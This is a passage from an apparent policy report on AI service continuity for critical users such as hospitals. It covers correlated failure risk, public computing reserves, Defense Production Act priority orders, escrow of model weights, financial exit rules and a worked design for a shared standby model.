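None of these calculations accounts for the greater harm a failure does on a day when the hospital badly needs the service. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Counterparty credit risk definitions and terminology*, part of the international rules for banks, distinguishes two kinds of wrong-way risk. General wrong-way risk arises when a trading partner's chance of default rises with broad market conditions. Specific wrong-way risk arises when the nature of the deal makes the bank's exposure to a partner rise with that partner's chance of default.

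For compute, a wave of cyberattacks that overloads providers while every defender needs more capacity would be a general wrong-way risk. If a government withdrew a model because it is good at finding flaws, that would be a specific wrong-way risk.

Let *N* be the amount a customer needs on a given day, and let *F* equal 1 if the provider fails that day and 0 if it doesn't. The average unmet need is

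E[*N* × *F*] = E[*N*] × P(*F* = 1) + Cov(*N*, *F*)

E is the average, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how much need and failure rise together. A positive covariance means wrong-way risk.

Suppose the hospital needs 1 unit of capacity on ordinary days and 10 on the 2 percent of days that are crises. The provider fails completely on 0.5 percent of ordinary days and 30 percent of crisis days. The average need is 1.18 units and the provider fails on 1.09 percent of days, which multiply to an average unmet need of 0.013 units a day. The true average is 0.065, five times as much. Most of the unmet need comes from the covariance between need and failure, which a customer who looked only at average need and average uptime would miss.

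The covariance is negative if the provider is less likely to fail when need is high. If emergencies tended to come during AI slumps, when developers had idle chips, the covariance could be negative for capacity but not for donated credits or response staff. A planner should therefore calculate wrong-way risk separately for each kind of promise.

### Getting real numbers

Incident records could supply some of the missing inputs if they covered more than one company. The nuclear industry has pooled such records for decades. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory search US nuclear plants' equipment failure reports for cases with a common cause and code them into a database for the regulator, the NRC. Engineers use the database to estimate common-cause parameters such as β. A single plant would have far too few of these failures for engineers to learn much from its records alone.

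Parts of a similar system for AI already exist. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 severe incidents into four types: infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. Reviewers agreed closely on the labels, so classifying incidents consistently seems feasible. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model services. AI companies are also most likely to share infrastructure, so these incidents deserve the closest check for a cause common to several companies.

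Public records can be less reliable. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), an AI incident monitor entry whose summary the monitor labels as AI-generated, lists Gemini among the services that failed on 3 September and says the companies confirmed the disruptions. But Google never confirmed a full Gemini outage. An analyst who relied on this entry would count one provider too many and overestimate β.

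A better record would give each outage's start, end, cause, affected models, supplier and site. It should also show whether customers with reserved capacity did better than those without it. Since suppliers' identities may be confidential, a neutral body might have to hold the full records and publish only the estimates based on them.

Drills could measure the links that ordinary incidents seldom test. A provider could ask a random fifth of its reservation holders to use their full capacity in the same busy hour, without warning its own operations staff. It would learn whether it had the capacity and whether the order of priority worked. The hospital could record how much of its normal work it completes while testing its backup model.

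A few successful drills are weak evidence that a provider would deliver in a crisis. If a provider passes ten in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent, using the usual 95 percent confidence limit. Lowering that limit to 5 percent would take 59 drills in a row without a failure. Drills also can't reproduce a frightened government's decision to suspend a model.

### The objection about false precision

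Critics can fairly object that the 48 percent estimate comes from multiplying guesses about events that have hardly ever happened. With ranges of 0.9 to 0.99 for power, 0.7 to 0.97 for the supplier, 0.5 to 0.95 for no suspension and 0.3 to 0.9 for priority, the result could be anywhere from 9 to 82 percent. A manager who reads "48 percent" in a summary won't see the guesses behind it and could be misled.

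The objection is strongest for suspension. Engineers can estimate how often power fails because the causes repeat. But officials and executives can change their minds, and one election or new law might make a probability based on the June order obsolete. For that link, planning for both outcomes makes more sense than arguing over whether the chance is 0.8 or 0.9.

But a plan that skips the estimate and simply lists the reservation as available assumes a probability of 100 percent, which is harder to defend than any figure in the range. Some results also hold even if the guesses are poor. Three equal providers at 80 percent load can't absorb the loss of one without dropping work or finding more capacity. And full delivery can't be more likely than the least likely condition it depends on. If the hospital can't get anyone to say that its chance of priority is above 50 percent, it should plan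 on getting its full reservation in no more than half of crises, however good the power supply and hardware contracts are.

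## Public computing reserves and mobilisation agreements

A hospital that can't count on its full reservation might hope for government help. Countries keep emergency stocks of oil and medicine. In 2020, the United States helped pool supercomputers from dozens of organisations to fight COVID-19, and later US plans for a public computing reserve grew out of that effort.

### The COVID-19 consortium

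The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium began in March 2020 as a voluntary partnership of government agencies, companies and universities. It lent computers and expert help to researchers studying the virus. By October 2021 it had 43 members and more than 600 petaflops of computing power, according to the US National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021). A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second. On paper, about 9,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could match the consortium at the high numerical precision scientists often need. The largest AI sites now have hundreds of thousands of chips.

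Researchers applied through a single website. Reviewers judged the scientific merit and likely benefit of each proposal, and specialists then matched approved projects to machines that suited their software. The consortium had a working system within its first week, largely because it used the National Science Foundation's existing tools for handling proposals. It reviewed more than 180 proposals and supported over 100 projects, including work on possible drugs, airflow and hospital use.

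The National Science and Technology Council credits these projects with helping researchers understand the virus, develop treatments and plan deliveries of medical supplies, but it doesn't estimate how much the extra computing sped up this work. The machines were already in use before the pandemic, so other scientists' projects had to wait. Staff ran the consortium on top of their normal jobs.

The hospital could not have used the consortium during a cyberattack. Members had no formal partnership agreements, so they limited the work to open research that anyone could publish. The Council lists cybersecurity and patient care among the important uses that this arrangement served poorly. The hospital also needs help the same night, and the consortium took a week to set up, which was very fast for a research programme.

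### A permanent reserve on paper

The Council proposed a standing organisation that could do the same for other emergencies, such as hurricanes and chemical spills. It gave this National Strategic Computing Reserve eight functions:

1. Set the rules for activating and running the reserve.
2. Recruit members from government, industry and universities.
3. Sign agreements with members on emergency use, payment and peacetime incentives.
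4. Find secure ways to share private data that researchers need.
5. Agree in advance how to work with federal agencies and companies.
6. Hold regular exercises, at least once a year.
7. During a crisis, choose projects, allocate machines and track results.
8. Afterwards, return the machines to normal use and apply the lessons.

A programme office would write the criteria for activation, and a separate federal body would approve each one. The office could also ask for activation in an emergency that nobody had planned for. This is a sensible division of power, but the Council left the criteria for later, so the reserve started without them.

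The Council's main idea for compensating federally funded computing centres was to buy them more capacity than they needed. Suppose a centre needs 100 machines and the reserve pays for another 20. In normal times the centre uses all 120. In return, in the rare event of an emergency, it has to hand over many more than the extra 20, perhaps 60, and manage with the rest. For commercial cloud companies, the Council suggested exploring reimbursement.

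It estimated that the programme office and the software linking the machines would each cost $2 million a year. The extra capacity would add 20 percent to an agency's yearly spending on computing resources, or $40 million for an agency that spends $200 million.

Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which builds supercomputers, was one of seven organisations and individuals that commented on the idea. It warned that an emergency could disrupt the reserve's own machines, which is an example of wrong-way risk. It also argued that members should not be able to opt out when their machines match a need. That rule would make the reserve more dependable, but some organisations might then refuse to join.

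### The exercise of August 2024

Twenty experts met in Washington on 21 August 2024 to discuss how the National Strategic Computing Reserve would work. Cohen and Patel (2024) describe the event, which their research institute ran for the government, in *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report*. The participants came from 14 organisations, of which most were federal agencies and national laboratories, two were universities and none were companies.

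The exercise covered two invented disasters, a huge leak of liquefied natural gas in Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier in Washington State. Participants considered the eruption at two points, one week and six months afterwards. In each case they listed the resources they could offer, who would use them, how to choose between requests and what legal powers they would need. Nobody moved any computing work between machines, so the exercise couldn't test how fast the reserve would be.

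The legal powers turned out to be the main obstacle. Participants thought agencies could solve most technical problems fairly quickly if they put in enough effort. But an agency can need months to get permission to share its resources, and sometimes a new law or an order from the president, even during a crisis. Notes from the session give examples:

- NASA would need emergency authority to let in people who aren't already in its systems.
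- The Defense Department allows only users with security clearances to run work on its supercomputers.
- The National Institutes of Health would need emergency authority to open some of its restricted data.

The participants also couldn't settle what the reserve was for. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has over a dozen emergencies in effect at once, and they agreed that the reserve should activate for only some of them, but more often than once per pandemic. They didn't decide whether it should support only research or also urgent operations, such as planning evacuation routes. The hospital's request would be operational, so the hospital might get nothing from a reserve that served only researchers.

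Cohen and Patel recommend regular exercises with more detailed scenarios, and talks with companies, universities and emergency managers. The 2024 scenarios were easier for the reserve to handle in one respect, because neither disaster began with an attack on computers or a shortage of them.

A pilot office now runs the project. NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal research on computing and networks, lists the Defense Department, the Energy Department, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation among the office's members. The latest activity on its page is a workshop in March 2025. That month, IDA's *A National Strategic Computing Reserve to Aid Disaster Response* (2025) said the reserve's final focus and scope were still undecided.

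The office's page does not list a budget. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) lists a government request of $7.8 billion for computing and networking research in the 2026 fiscal year, but its section on computing infrastructure does not mention the reserve. The office may have money in another programme, but there is no public sign that it has bought spare machines or signed contracts for emergency capacity, so the hospital should not include the reserve in its plans yet.

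### A reserve for the military

In August 2026 the Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), a US think tank, argued that the Pentagon should establish a Strategic Compute Reserve. The military would negotiate access to commercial data centres and certify their security in peacetime, so that they could switch to classified work when a war began.

The think tank bases its case partly on Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. In the first 38 days, US forces used an AI system called Maven to help find and strike targets, and their daily use rose by 4,425 percent to a peak of 20 billion tokens. The think tank argues that a war with China would need far more compute than the Pentagon has planned for. *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* (Ma, 2026) reports a retired general's warning that a shortage of compute would be "catastrophic".

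Twenty billion tokens a day is about 14 million a minute. OpenAI lets eligible commercial customers request more than a billion a minute, so the peak was small compared with what a large provider can supply. The tokens may not all take the same computing power to process, but the comparison suggests the military was more likely to run short of secure capacity than of chips in general. That makes peacetime certification the most useful part of the proposal. A data centre can't handle secret targeting data until it has cleared staff, protected networks and a way to keep other customers' work separate. Arranging all that after a war starts could take months.

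Such a reserve could make things worse for the hospital. If the hospital's provider enrolled a data centre in the scheme, the military could take over the machines reserved for the hospital just as a wave of wartime cyberattacks began. Customers should therefore ask providers whether a government has a prior claim on their capacity.

### How the air fleet performed

The think tank's model is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, a scheme from the early 1950s in which US airlines promise aircraft and crews to the military. In return, they can compete for the government's peacetime passenger and cargo business. The military can call up the fleet in three stages, for a regional crisis, a major war or a national mobilisation. Airlines have 24 to 48 hours to provide the aircraft, depending on the stage. The government pays them at agreed rates and can insure the aircraft if commercial insurers won't.

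The military has activated the fleet three times.

| Activation | What the airlines did |
|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1990–91 | Two stages; with volunteers, airlines carried about two-thirds of the troops and a quarter of the air cargo |
| Iraq War, 2003 | First stage only, for passenger aircraft |
| Evacuation of Afghanistan, 2021 | 18 aircraft from six airlines, flying evacuees onward from bases outside the country |

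This is a good record, although the military has never tested the third stage in a real emergency. During the Gulf War, some crews had to fly to airfields within range of Iraqi missiles, and airlines worried about losing customers to competitors while their aircraft were away. The scheme still attracts imitators, such as the programme for commercial space companies described in Davenport's *US Commercial Augmentation Space Reserve*.

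Airlines had aircraft to spare in early 1991 and in 2003 because war frightened many people out of flying. AI providers might not have spare capacity in a war that included cyberattacks, because hospitals, banks and power companies would probably need more AI at the same time as the military. The military would then be taking machines from customers who urgently needed them. Data centres also can't be moved out of danger as aircraft can, and the Iranian strikes of March 2026 showed that an enemy may attack them directly.

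A compute version could still copy the stages and payments. In the first stage, a provider might release 5 percent of its capacity by pausing its own research. Paying customers would lose access to machines only in a later stage, with notice and compensation. These details would determine who bears the burden of the reserve, so customers as well as providers should have a say in them.

### Orders that a provider can't refuse

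A government can also use the law to get priority over a company's other customers. Under the US Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can require a company to fulfil contracts needed for national defence before its other contracts. The Act's definition of national defence includes emergency preparedness and protecting critical infrastructure, so an order need not come from the military. Congress has to renew the Act's main powers periodically.

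The Commerce Department runs the system for most industrial goods and services, using two ratings. An order rated DO goes ahead of all unrated orders, and one rated DX goes ahead of DO orders too. A company normally has to accept a rated order for something it already supplies, and it can't charge the government more than it charges comparable customers. In an emergency, it may have as little as six hours to accept or reject the order.

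Suppose a provider has 100 machines. Customers have reserved 70, the provider is using 20 for its own research, and 10 are idle. It then receives a rated order for 40. The provider would have to take 10 machines from its customers if it used the idle ones and stopped its research, or 30 if it kept its research running. The rules don't rank unrated customers against each other, so the provider would decide whether a hospital or an online retailer lost its machines.

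The hospital would probably get no damages, because the Act protects companies from liability for breaking other contracts to comply with it. In the 1960s the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas delivered airliners late to Eastern Air Lines while military orders for the Vietnam War took priority. Eastern sued, and in 1976 a federal appeals court held that the Act could excuse such delays even when the government had asked for priority informally. An official's phone call to a cloud company might therefore weaken a customer's claim.

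Priority orders could also help the hospital. Because the Act covers critical infrastructure, the hospital could ask a federal agency to approve a priority rating for its order, which would put it ahead of ordinary customers. But it would have to find and persuade the right agency during the attack, and every other hospital in trouble could do the same. A federal health or cyber agency could prepare by deciding in advance which organisations would qualify.

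There appears to be no public case of a priority order taking cloud or AI capacity away from a commercial customer. A 2023 executive order used the Act's information-gathering powers to make developers report on very large models and computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, officials reportedly threatened to use the Act to obtain Claude on the military's terms, but they labelled the company a supply-chain risk instead.

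An order for standard computing capacity would be fairly hard to challenge legally, because the Act covers services as well as goods, but it could only draw on machines that already exist. An order for a model with its safeguards removed would be much easier to challenge, because a company can refuse to supply something it doesn't normally sell.

A government can compel even companies that never joined a reserve to provide computing capacity. But an order issued without preparation may secure machines that nobody has certified, on a network the user can't reach. Companies might also build less capacity if they expected the government to take it often. Voluntary agreements allow time for testing and let both sides settle the price, though a member may hesitate in an emergency. The best arrangement is probably a voluntary contract with a priority order as a backup.

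Competing AI companies might worry that planning together would break competition law. The US Defense Production Act allows government-supervised voluntary agreements that give participants a legal defence, and FEMA used one for medical supplies during the pandemic. AI providers could use such an agreement to decide which of them would take over a failed provider's essential customers.

### Tokens for urgent computing

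Research computing centres have tried a simpler way to give emergencies priority. In the mid-2000s Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago developed SPRUCE, the Special Priority and Urgent Computing Environment, for a network of US research supercomputers. These supercomputers normally ran jobs from a queue, where a large job could wait for days, by which time a storm forecast would be useless.

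SPRUCE gave approved teams tokens, which were codes they could keep until an emergency. To use a token, the holder activated it, listed who could use it and submitted a job with a level of urgency. Each computing centre had decided in advance how to handle each level. A less urgent job might go to the front of the queue, while the most urgent could stop work already running. Weather researchers used the system to forecast severe storms.

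Someone had therefore approved the users, set the trigger and agreed on preemption before the storm. Teams could also check that their software still worked on each machine. An AI provider could give a hospital a similar token, with an expiry time and a limit on text per minute. The hospital could activate it late on a Friday without waiting for a manager to review its case.

The difficulty is deciding how many tokens to issue. If a provider can interrupt enough work to serve 20 hospitals but gives tokens to 200, most of them will get no help in a national attack. If it issues only 20, a hospital without a token will get no help even when it is the only one that needs it. A reasonable compromise would be to guarantee each token holder a small amount of computing and let holders share any other free capacity. False alarms would also need a mild penalty, since a harsh one might make a small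 hospital wait too long before asking for help.

### Idle machines, borrowed machines and options

A government that wants 10,000 chips for a two-week emergency can keep them idle, lend them to researchers until it needs them, or pay a cloud company for an option, which is the right to rent them at an agreed price. The table compares the costs using illustrative prices. A chip normally costs $2 an hour, the option fee is 10 percent of that, and the price doubles when the government uses chips under the option.

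| | Idle machines | Preemptible research machines | Option on commercial capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in a year without a crisis | $175 million | $175 million, but researchers get the use of the machines | $17.5 million |
| Extra cost of a two-week crisis | Little | $6.7 million of delayed research | $13.4 million |
| Likely speed | Minutes, if the machines are on and the software is loaded | Minutes to hours, while researchers save their work | Hours to days, while the provider moves other customers |
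| Main exposure to the same crisis | Loss of power or network at the site | The same, and researchers may need the machines for the crisis itself | Demand surges, a provider's pause or bankruptcy, competing government orders |

In a quiet year, idle machines cost ten times as much as the option, and their chips would become outdated while unused. A government that bought many of them during a shortage would also raise prices for everyone else. Idle machines make sense for a small amount of work that can't stop for even an hour, preferably at a site with its own power.

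Preemptible research machines are the best value if the research is worth funding anyway. They are the closest option to what the COVID-19 consortium did, except that the researchers would know from the start that they might have to stop, so they could save their work regularly and avoid tight deadlines. Pausing their research could still do harm if it turned out to be useful in the emergency.

Options are the cheapest way to get a very large reserve, but they depend most on the companies and data centres that might be in trouble during a crisis. A provider might also sell the same spare machines to several governments. A contract could forbid this and allow surprise tests, since a government that never exercises its option has no other way to find out whether the provider has done so.

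A government with 10,000 free chips might still be unable to run the hospital's usual model, because Anthropic doesn't distribute copies of Claude. The reserve could offer an *open-weight* model, one whose developer publishes the weights for others to run. To use it, the hospital would need to have tested it on its own logs before the attack and to have permission to send patient data to a government machine.

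## Escrow and custody by third parties

With escrow, an independent agent could hold a copy of a model such as Claude and, in an emergency, release it for others to run. Software companies have used escrow for decades, but an AI model is much harder to hand over than ordinary software.

### What an agent can hold

| Asset | What the hospital gets on release | How soon it can use it | What is still missing |
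|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Cash for staff or another provider | About a day | Capacity to buy |
| Usage credits | Free use of the provider's models | Minutes, if its account is ready | A working service, permission and priority |
| Weights and the software to run them | A copy of the model that someone else can run | Hours on prepared machines, otherwise days to weeks | Chips, power, operators and updates |
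| Access keys | Control of a system, or use of an encrypted model already in place | Minutes to hours | The system itself and people who understand it |
| Chips | Machines | Hours if they are already running, months if someone has to move them | A model, a network connection and operators |

The times are rough estimates, because there seem to be no published tests with a leading AI model.

**Money** is the easiest asset for a third party to hold. *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?*, a paper in Internet Policy Review, uses the term "continuity-funding gap" for a shortage of money to run a failing provider's service while customers leave. The UK government filled that gap for UKCloud with £20 million in working capital and a promise to cover some of the liquidator's costs, and customers had moved elsewhere within about four months. An escrow fund could fill the gap without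 government help, but the fund would have to be very large for a large AI developer. Anthropic spent $13 million a day on serving paying customers in early 2026, so 30 days of service at that rate would require about $390 million.

Holding usage credits in escrow would only save the hospital the wait for a provider's approval. A national cyber agency that already held credits could assign some to the hospital within minutes of confirming the attack.

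Running a frontier model's **weights** usually requires machines on the scale of a data centre, as Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) points out. A model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fill the memory of 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. An operator using eight-chip servers would need four of them, and the 32 chips would cost about $46,000 a month at $2 an hour per chip. That price is manageable, but only if someone has reserved the machines in advance. The machines also have to be the right kind, because software written for Google's TPUs won't run on Nvidia's processors without extra work.

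One of the two kinds of **access key** is an administrator's login to the provider's live system. Placing this login in escrow can work for an application that serves a single customer, but it would be reckless for Claude, because whoever held the login could control the service for every customer.

The other kind unlocks an encrypted model on machines outside the provider's control. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes a draft specification for this, Weight Custody Manifest. A custodian releases the key only to a machine that can prove it is running approved software. The machine must renew its permission regularly, and must stop the model and erase the key if the permission lapses. In a demonstration published in September 2026, the software released a placeholder key to an approved setup and refused a modified one. The test used synthetic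 evidence and no real weights, so it shows that the decision rule works but not that the hardware would keep a valuable model secret.

### Escrow for software and cloud services

In ordinary software escrow, a developer deposits its source code with an agent, who gives it to the customer if the developer fails. The code alone is often not enough to rebuild a working program. A fuller deposit adds the tools, libraries and build instructions, according to Escode's *What is Software Escrow?* (2026), a guide from a company that sells escrow services. For cloud software, the agent may also hold logins, recent copies of the customer's data and a dormant copy of the service that it can switch on.

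The usual triggers for release are insolvency, the end of support, a serious breach that the developer doesn't fix, a change of ownership and a failure to update the deposit. These suit a company whose payroll supplier has gone out of business, but they are too slow for the hospital, which can't wait through a notice period while intruders are in its network.

Several companies now sell AI escrow. Escode's version covers weights, training settings, descriptions of the training data and hardware requirements. Codekeeper offers to copy a customer's AI setup every day and check it every month, and lists OpenAI and Anthropic models among those it works with. Neither company names a leading developer that has deposited its weights. There appears to be no documented case from 2025 or 2026 of a developer putting a frontier model in escrow for customers, or of a provider putting computing capacity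 in escrow. Such contracts are often confidential, so unreported cases could exist.

Many AI suppliers could not deposit the model because they build their products on models that belong to someone else. Some tell customers that they can't accept certain commitments for this reason, according to Mondaq's *Agentic AI Supply Risk*. Escode suggests that these suppliers place in escrow the key to the account they hold with the model's developer. That would help if the supplier went bankrupt, but not if the developer had switched the model off.

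### Exit rules for banks

Financial regulators already make banks plan for losing an important supplier. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to have exit plans for technology services that support critical or important functions. A firm must be able to leave a provider without disrupting its business or harming its clients. It must identify alternatives, work out how to move its data and test the plan.

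Under DORA, the contract must also require the supplier to return the firm's data in an accessible format if the supplier becomes insolvent, and to keep providing the service for an "adequate transition period" while the firm moves. Before signing, the firm must consider whether it could easily replace the supplier, and whether several of its contracts lead back to the same supplier or to closely connected ones, as they would if it bought Fable 5 through two cloud companies.

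The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, distinguishes a planned exit from a "stressed exit", for example after a supplier's insolvency. The PRA's *SS2/21* asks firms to consider temporary measures, including escrow, that would let them keep using a technology after a contract ends, but it doesn't prescribe a method. DORA's articles on exit plans don't mention escrow, although escrow companies advertise their services as a way to comply.

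A transition period protects a bank only if the supplier is still able and allowed to run the service. In June 2026, a transition clause could not have let Anthropic keep supplying Fable 5 to foreign customers for another month. The rules would have helped more with planning beforehand, because a bank with a tested exit plan would have known which model to move to.

The EU and UK do not yet directly supervise the leading AI developers, as they do the most important suppliers. The EU has designated 19 companies as critical, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, according to UA.News' *EU may extend financial oversight to AI companies*. Companies can also ask to be designated, and the official who runs the EU scheme says AI companies are interested (Portfolio's *Léptek a hatóságok a történelmi léptékű támadások után* (2026)). The UK has designated nine companies,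 according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*, and none is primarily an AI developer. British MPs have said the government may need to designate some AI developers, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*.

For now, most of the pressure on AI developers comes through their customers' contracts. In July 2026, EU supervisors issued a statement on frontier AI that sets expectations for financial firms but creates no new legal duties for the developers (see Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*). A hospital is outside these rules and has less bargaining power than a large bank, but it could ask for the same clauses.

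### A deposit the provider would lose

Exit rules don't stop a provider from selling a customer's reserved capacity to someone who will pay more. A provider could make its promise more believable by depositing money with an escrow agent, who would pay it to customers if the provider diverted their capacity.

The deposit has to be larger than it first appears. Let *G* be the provider's gain from diverting capacity, *q* the chance that customers can prove it, and *D* the deposit. The provider expects to lose *q* × *D*, so diversion doesn't pay if

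*D* > *G* / *q*

If the provider gains $30 million by breaking its promise and customers can prove the breach half the time, the deposit must exceed $60 million to make the breach unprofitable. With a $40 million deposit, the provider's expected loss would be only $20 million, so it would still gain $10 million on average.

Better evidence reduces the deposit needed. If an independent monitor raised the chance of proving that a provider had cheated from 50 to 90 percent, $33.4 million would be enough. If the chance of proof stayed at 50 percent and an honest provider had a 5 percent chance of losing the deposit by mistake, cheating would raise the chance of losing it by only 45 percentage points, and the deposit would have to exceed $66.7 million. The calculation leaves out the future business a provider would lose if customers caught it cheating, which would reduce the deposit needed.

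American courts generally refuse to enforce a payment that is a penalty rather than a reasonable estimate of the customers' losses. Even a large deposit may pass this test, because an outage could cause large losses. If 40 customers could each lose $2 million in a two-day outage, a $60 million deposit would be easy to justify against a total loss of $80 million.

The deposit deters a provider from choosing to break its promise, but it can't prevent an outage caused by a drone strike, and a provider would reasonably insist on an exception for government orders it had to obey. The deposit also doesn't replace the lost machines. Forty hospitals sharing $60 million would get $1.5 million each, which could pay for a lot of recovery work, but there might be no spare capacity for them to buy on the night of the attack.

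### Chips held in another country

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a much larger deposit for a different purpose. If the United States seemed likely to develop AI that could threaten other countries' survival, those countries might attack first. To reassure them, the US could place something valuable beyond its control and agree to forfeit it for breaking a promise of restraint.

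Chips are a promising asset for this because their owner can use them remotely. The US could house many of them in a jurisdiction it had little control over and still train and run models on them. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Patell and Guest describe the idea as speculative and think the US would be very unlikely to accept it today. They also identify three difficulties, each of which is different for a company that promises capacity to its customers.

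The first problem is when to return the deposit. A country could behave well until it got its property back and then attack. Chips reduce this problem because the host can keep them indefinitely while the owner still benefits from them. A company's promise is easier to handle because it has an end date. The agent could keep the deposit until, say, six months after the contract ends, to give customers time to make claims.

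The right size for a deposit is as hard to set for a company as for a country. A small deposit won't deter an aggressive country, and a large one may be politically impossible. Powerful AI might also make the US so rich that a sum that seems huge now would hardly matter. Similarly, a deposit that a provider agreed to in a quiet year could be small compared with what a desperate buyer would pay in a crisis. If the gain from diversion tripled to $90 million, the $60 million deposit would also have to triple, to $180 million. Patell and Guest suggest that the amount could grow over time, and a provider's deposit could rise with the market price of compute.

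The third difficulty is that a country with overwhelming military power could take its chips back by force, although the host might destroy them first. A company could instead ask a court to block the transfer or persuade its government to claim the machines. If the company still managed them remotely, it could lock the custodian out.

Technical controls may eventually let a custodian decide who uses the machines. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that run only with a valid licence, which a custodian could issue, and chips that can prove where they are. But protecting such chips against tampering is still an open problem, and a fault in the licensing system during an emergency could stop all the chips that depend on it.

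The two purposes also require opposite things from the host. Destroying the chips would punish a country that had broken its promise, but it would leave the hospital with nothing. A custodian acting for customers would have to hand over working chips and a model the customers were allowed to use.

### A standby copy for 40 hospitals

Escrow would come closest to restoring a service if it combined several of these assets. Suppose 40 hospitals want a backup for the AI model their security teams use. The provider, an escrow agent and a separate cloud operator could arrange it as follows.

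1. **Deposit.** The provider encrypts an older version of the model and stores it with the operator, along with the software, safety filters and instructions for running it. The agent holds the key. The hospitals pay a month's operating costs into a fund.
2. **Verification.** The agent's engineers start the model without help from the provider and check its answers against a fixed set of questions. An easier check, that the files are complete and undamaged, would not show that anyone could run them.
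3. **Regular test.** Every three months, each hospital sends an hour of its normal work to the standby copy. This would reveal expired passwords, prompts that no longer work and machines that are too slow.
4. **Trigger.** An independent monitor measures the provider's service. If the hospitals get less than half of their reserved capacity for two hours, the agent must act. A hospital doesn't have to prove why the service failed.
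5. **Release.** The agent sends the key to the operator's approved machines, and the hospitals get access to the running model but never receive the weights.
6. **Operation.** The operator's staff run the model and its safety filters, and the fund pays them. Each hospital has a guaranteed minimum and a share of whatever is free.
7. **Return.** Once the provider has given normal service for a week, the hospitals move back in groups. The operator then deletes their data, and the agent lets the key expire. If the provider has gone out of business, the standby closes on a date set in the contract.

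Escrowing an older version makes sense because the provider would lose less if someone stole it. Developers may still refuse. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the leading labs don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear that others will use them to train competing ones. Keeping the weights encrypted and away from customers would partly address that fear.

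An existing escrow company could be the agent, since it knows how to hold and check deposits and handle disputes. It probably couldn't run a large AI model, so it would need an operator with suitable machines. A bank would be better suited to hold the fund. A public agency might be more trusted to judge emergencies, but it would have a conflict of interest if its own government had ordered the suspension.

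Escode says that developers usually pay the setup fee of £750 to £1,250, and that customers usually pay £1,400 to £1,850 a year to keep the agreement going. When customers pay the yearly fee, the protection continues even if the developer runs short of money. Checking the deposit costs from £1,500 to more than £15,000. These prices are for ordinary software, and the machines for an AI model would cost far more. One running copy on 32 chips would cost each of the 40 hospitals about $1,150 a month. If an attack on all 40 required ten copies, each would pay about $11,500 a month. The operator could lower the price by using the chips for interruptible work on ordinary days.

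### What could defeat the standby

Shared power is the simplest problem to avoid. The standby should be on a different electricity grid from the provider's main data centres. The agent's key service also needs a second site, because a local power cut could otherwise leave the hospitals with a working copy that nobody could unlock.

**Shared suppliers** are harder to avoid, because the companies best able to run a large model already supply its developer. If AWS hosted the standby for Claude, one fault at AWS might stop both the standby and the main service. A smaller operator would be more independent but more likely to go bankrupt. The hospitals could ask for a list of the operator's suppliers and compare it with the provider's.

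A suspension order could stop the standby completely, because placing the model in escrow doesn't change who may legally use it. Handing over the weights might make matters worse, since giving a foreign operator a copy of the model looks more like an export than answering a foreigner's questions does. The government could also order the custodian to stop renewing the key, which would shut the model down. The standby would need an exemption agreed in advance.

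Theft becomes more likely with every extra copy. If each storage site had an independent 1 percent chance of having the weights stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft across ten sites would be 9.6 percent. This favours one deposit shared by many customers. Encryption helps protect the weights in storage, but a machine has to decrypt them to run the model. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that proving the software is the approved version doesn't remove any function it contains for exporting the weights. The encryption would also have to withstand attacks that use the weaknesses AI models helped researchers find in late 2026. In December the British banking supervisor asked banks for contingency plans to protect their encryption, according to Portfolio.

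A **disputed trigger** could delay help when it is most urgent. The provider might blame the hospital's network, or say that the monitor was wrong. Escrow contracts often send such disputes to arbitration, which is reasonable for source code but too slow during an attack. ITWeb's *Is escrow necessary or relevant to AI?*, an article that argues for escrow, attributes most failures of continuity to delay, including time spent on legal arguments. That claim suits the escrow industry, but it seems right for an emergency. The agent should release the key first and let an arbitrator decide afterwards. A mistaken release would do the provider little harm, because the hospitals never get a copy of the model, and they could pay a fee for a false alarm.

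### A second provider or an open-weight model

The hospital has two simpler alternatives. It could use a second provider all the time, or run an open-weight model itself.

| | Escrowed standby | Second live provider | Open-weight model run by the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to switch | Hours | Minutes | Minutes, if the machines are on |
| Main provider goes bankrupt | Works while the fund lasts | Works | Works |
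| Government suspends the main model | Works only if the copy is exempt | Works unless the order covers similar models | Works unless the government bans its use |
| Demand surges | Works up to the capacity set aside | Depends on the hospital's priority | Works up to the hospital's own capacity |
| Change for staff | Little, if they know the older version | New prompts and different results | New prompts, and machines to maintain |

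A great advantage of a second provider is that everyday use tests it. Form3, a payments company and one of the nine that UK regulators supervise, runs its service on several clouds at once so that payments continue when one fails. The hospital could send a fifth of its log analysis to a second provider every day. It would still have to reserve capacity there for the rest, because the daily share doesn't guarantee it. A full second reservation would cost another $36,000 a month at the earlier example price. That is more than a share in the escrowed standby, but the hospital wouldn't need an agent, a trigger or the first provider's permission.

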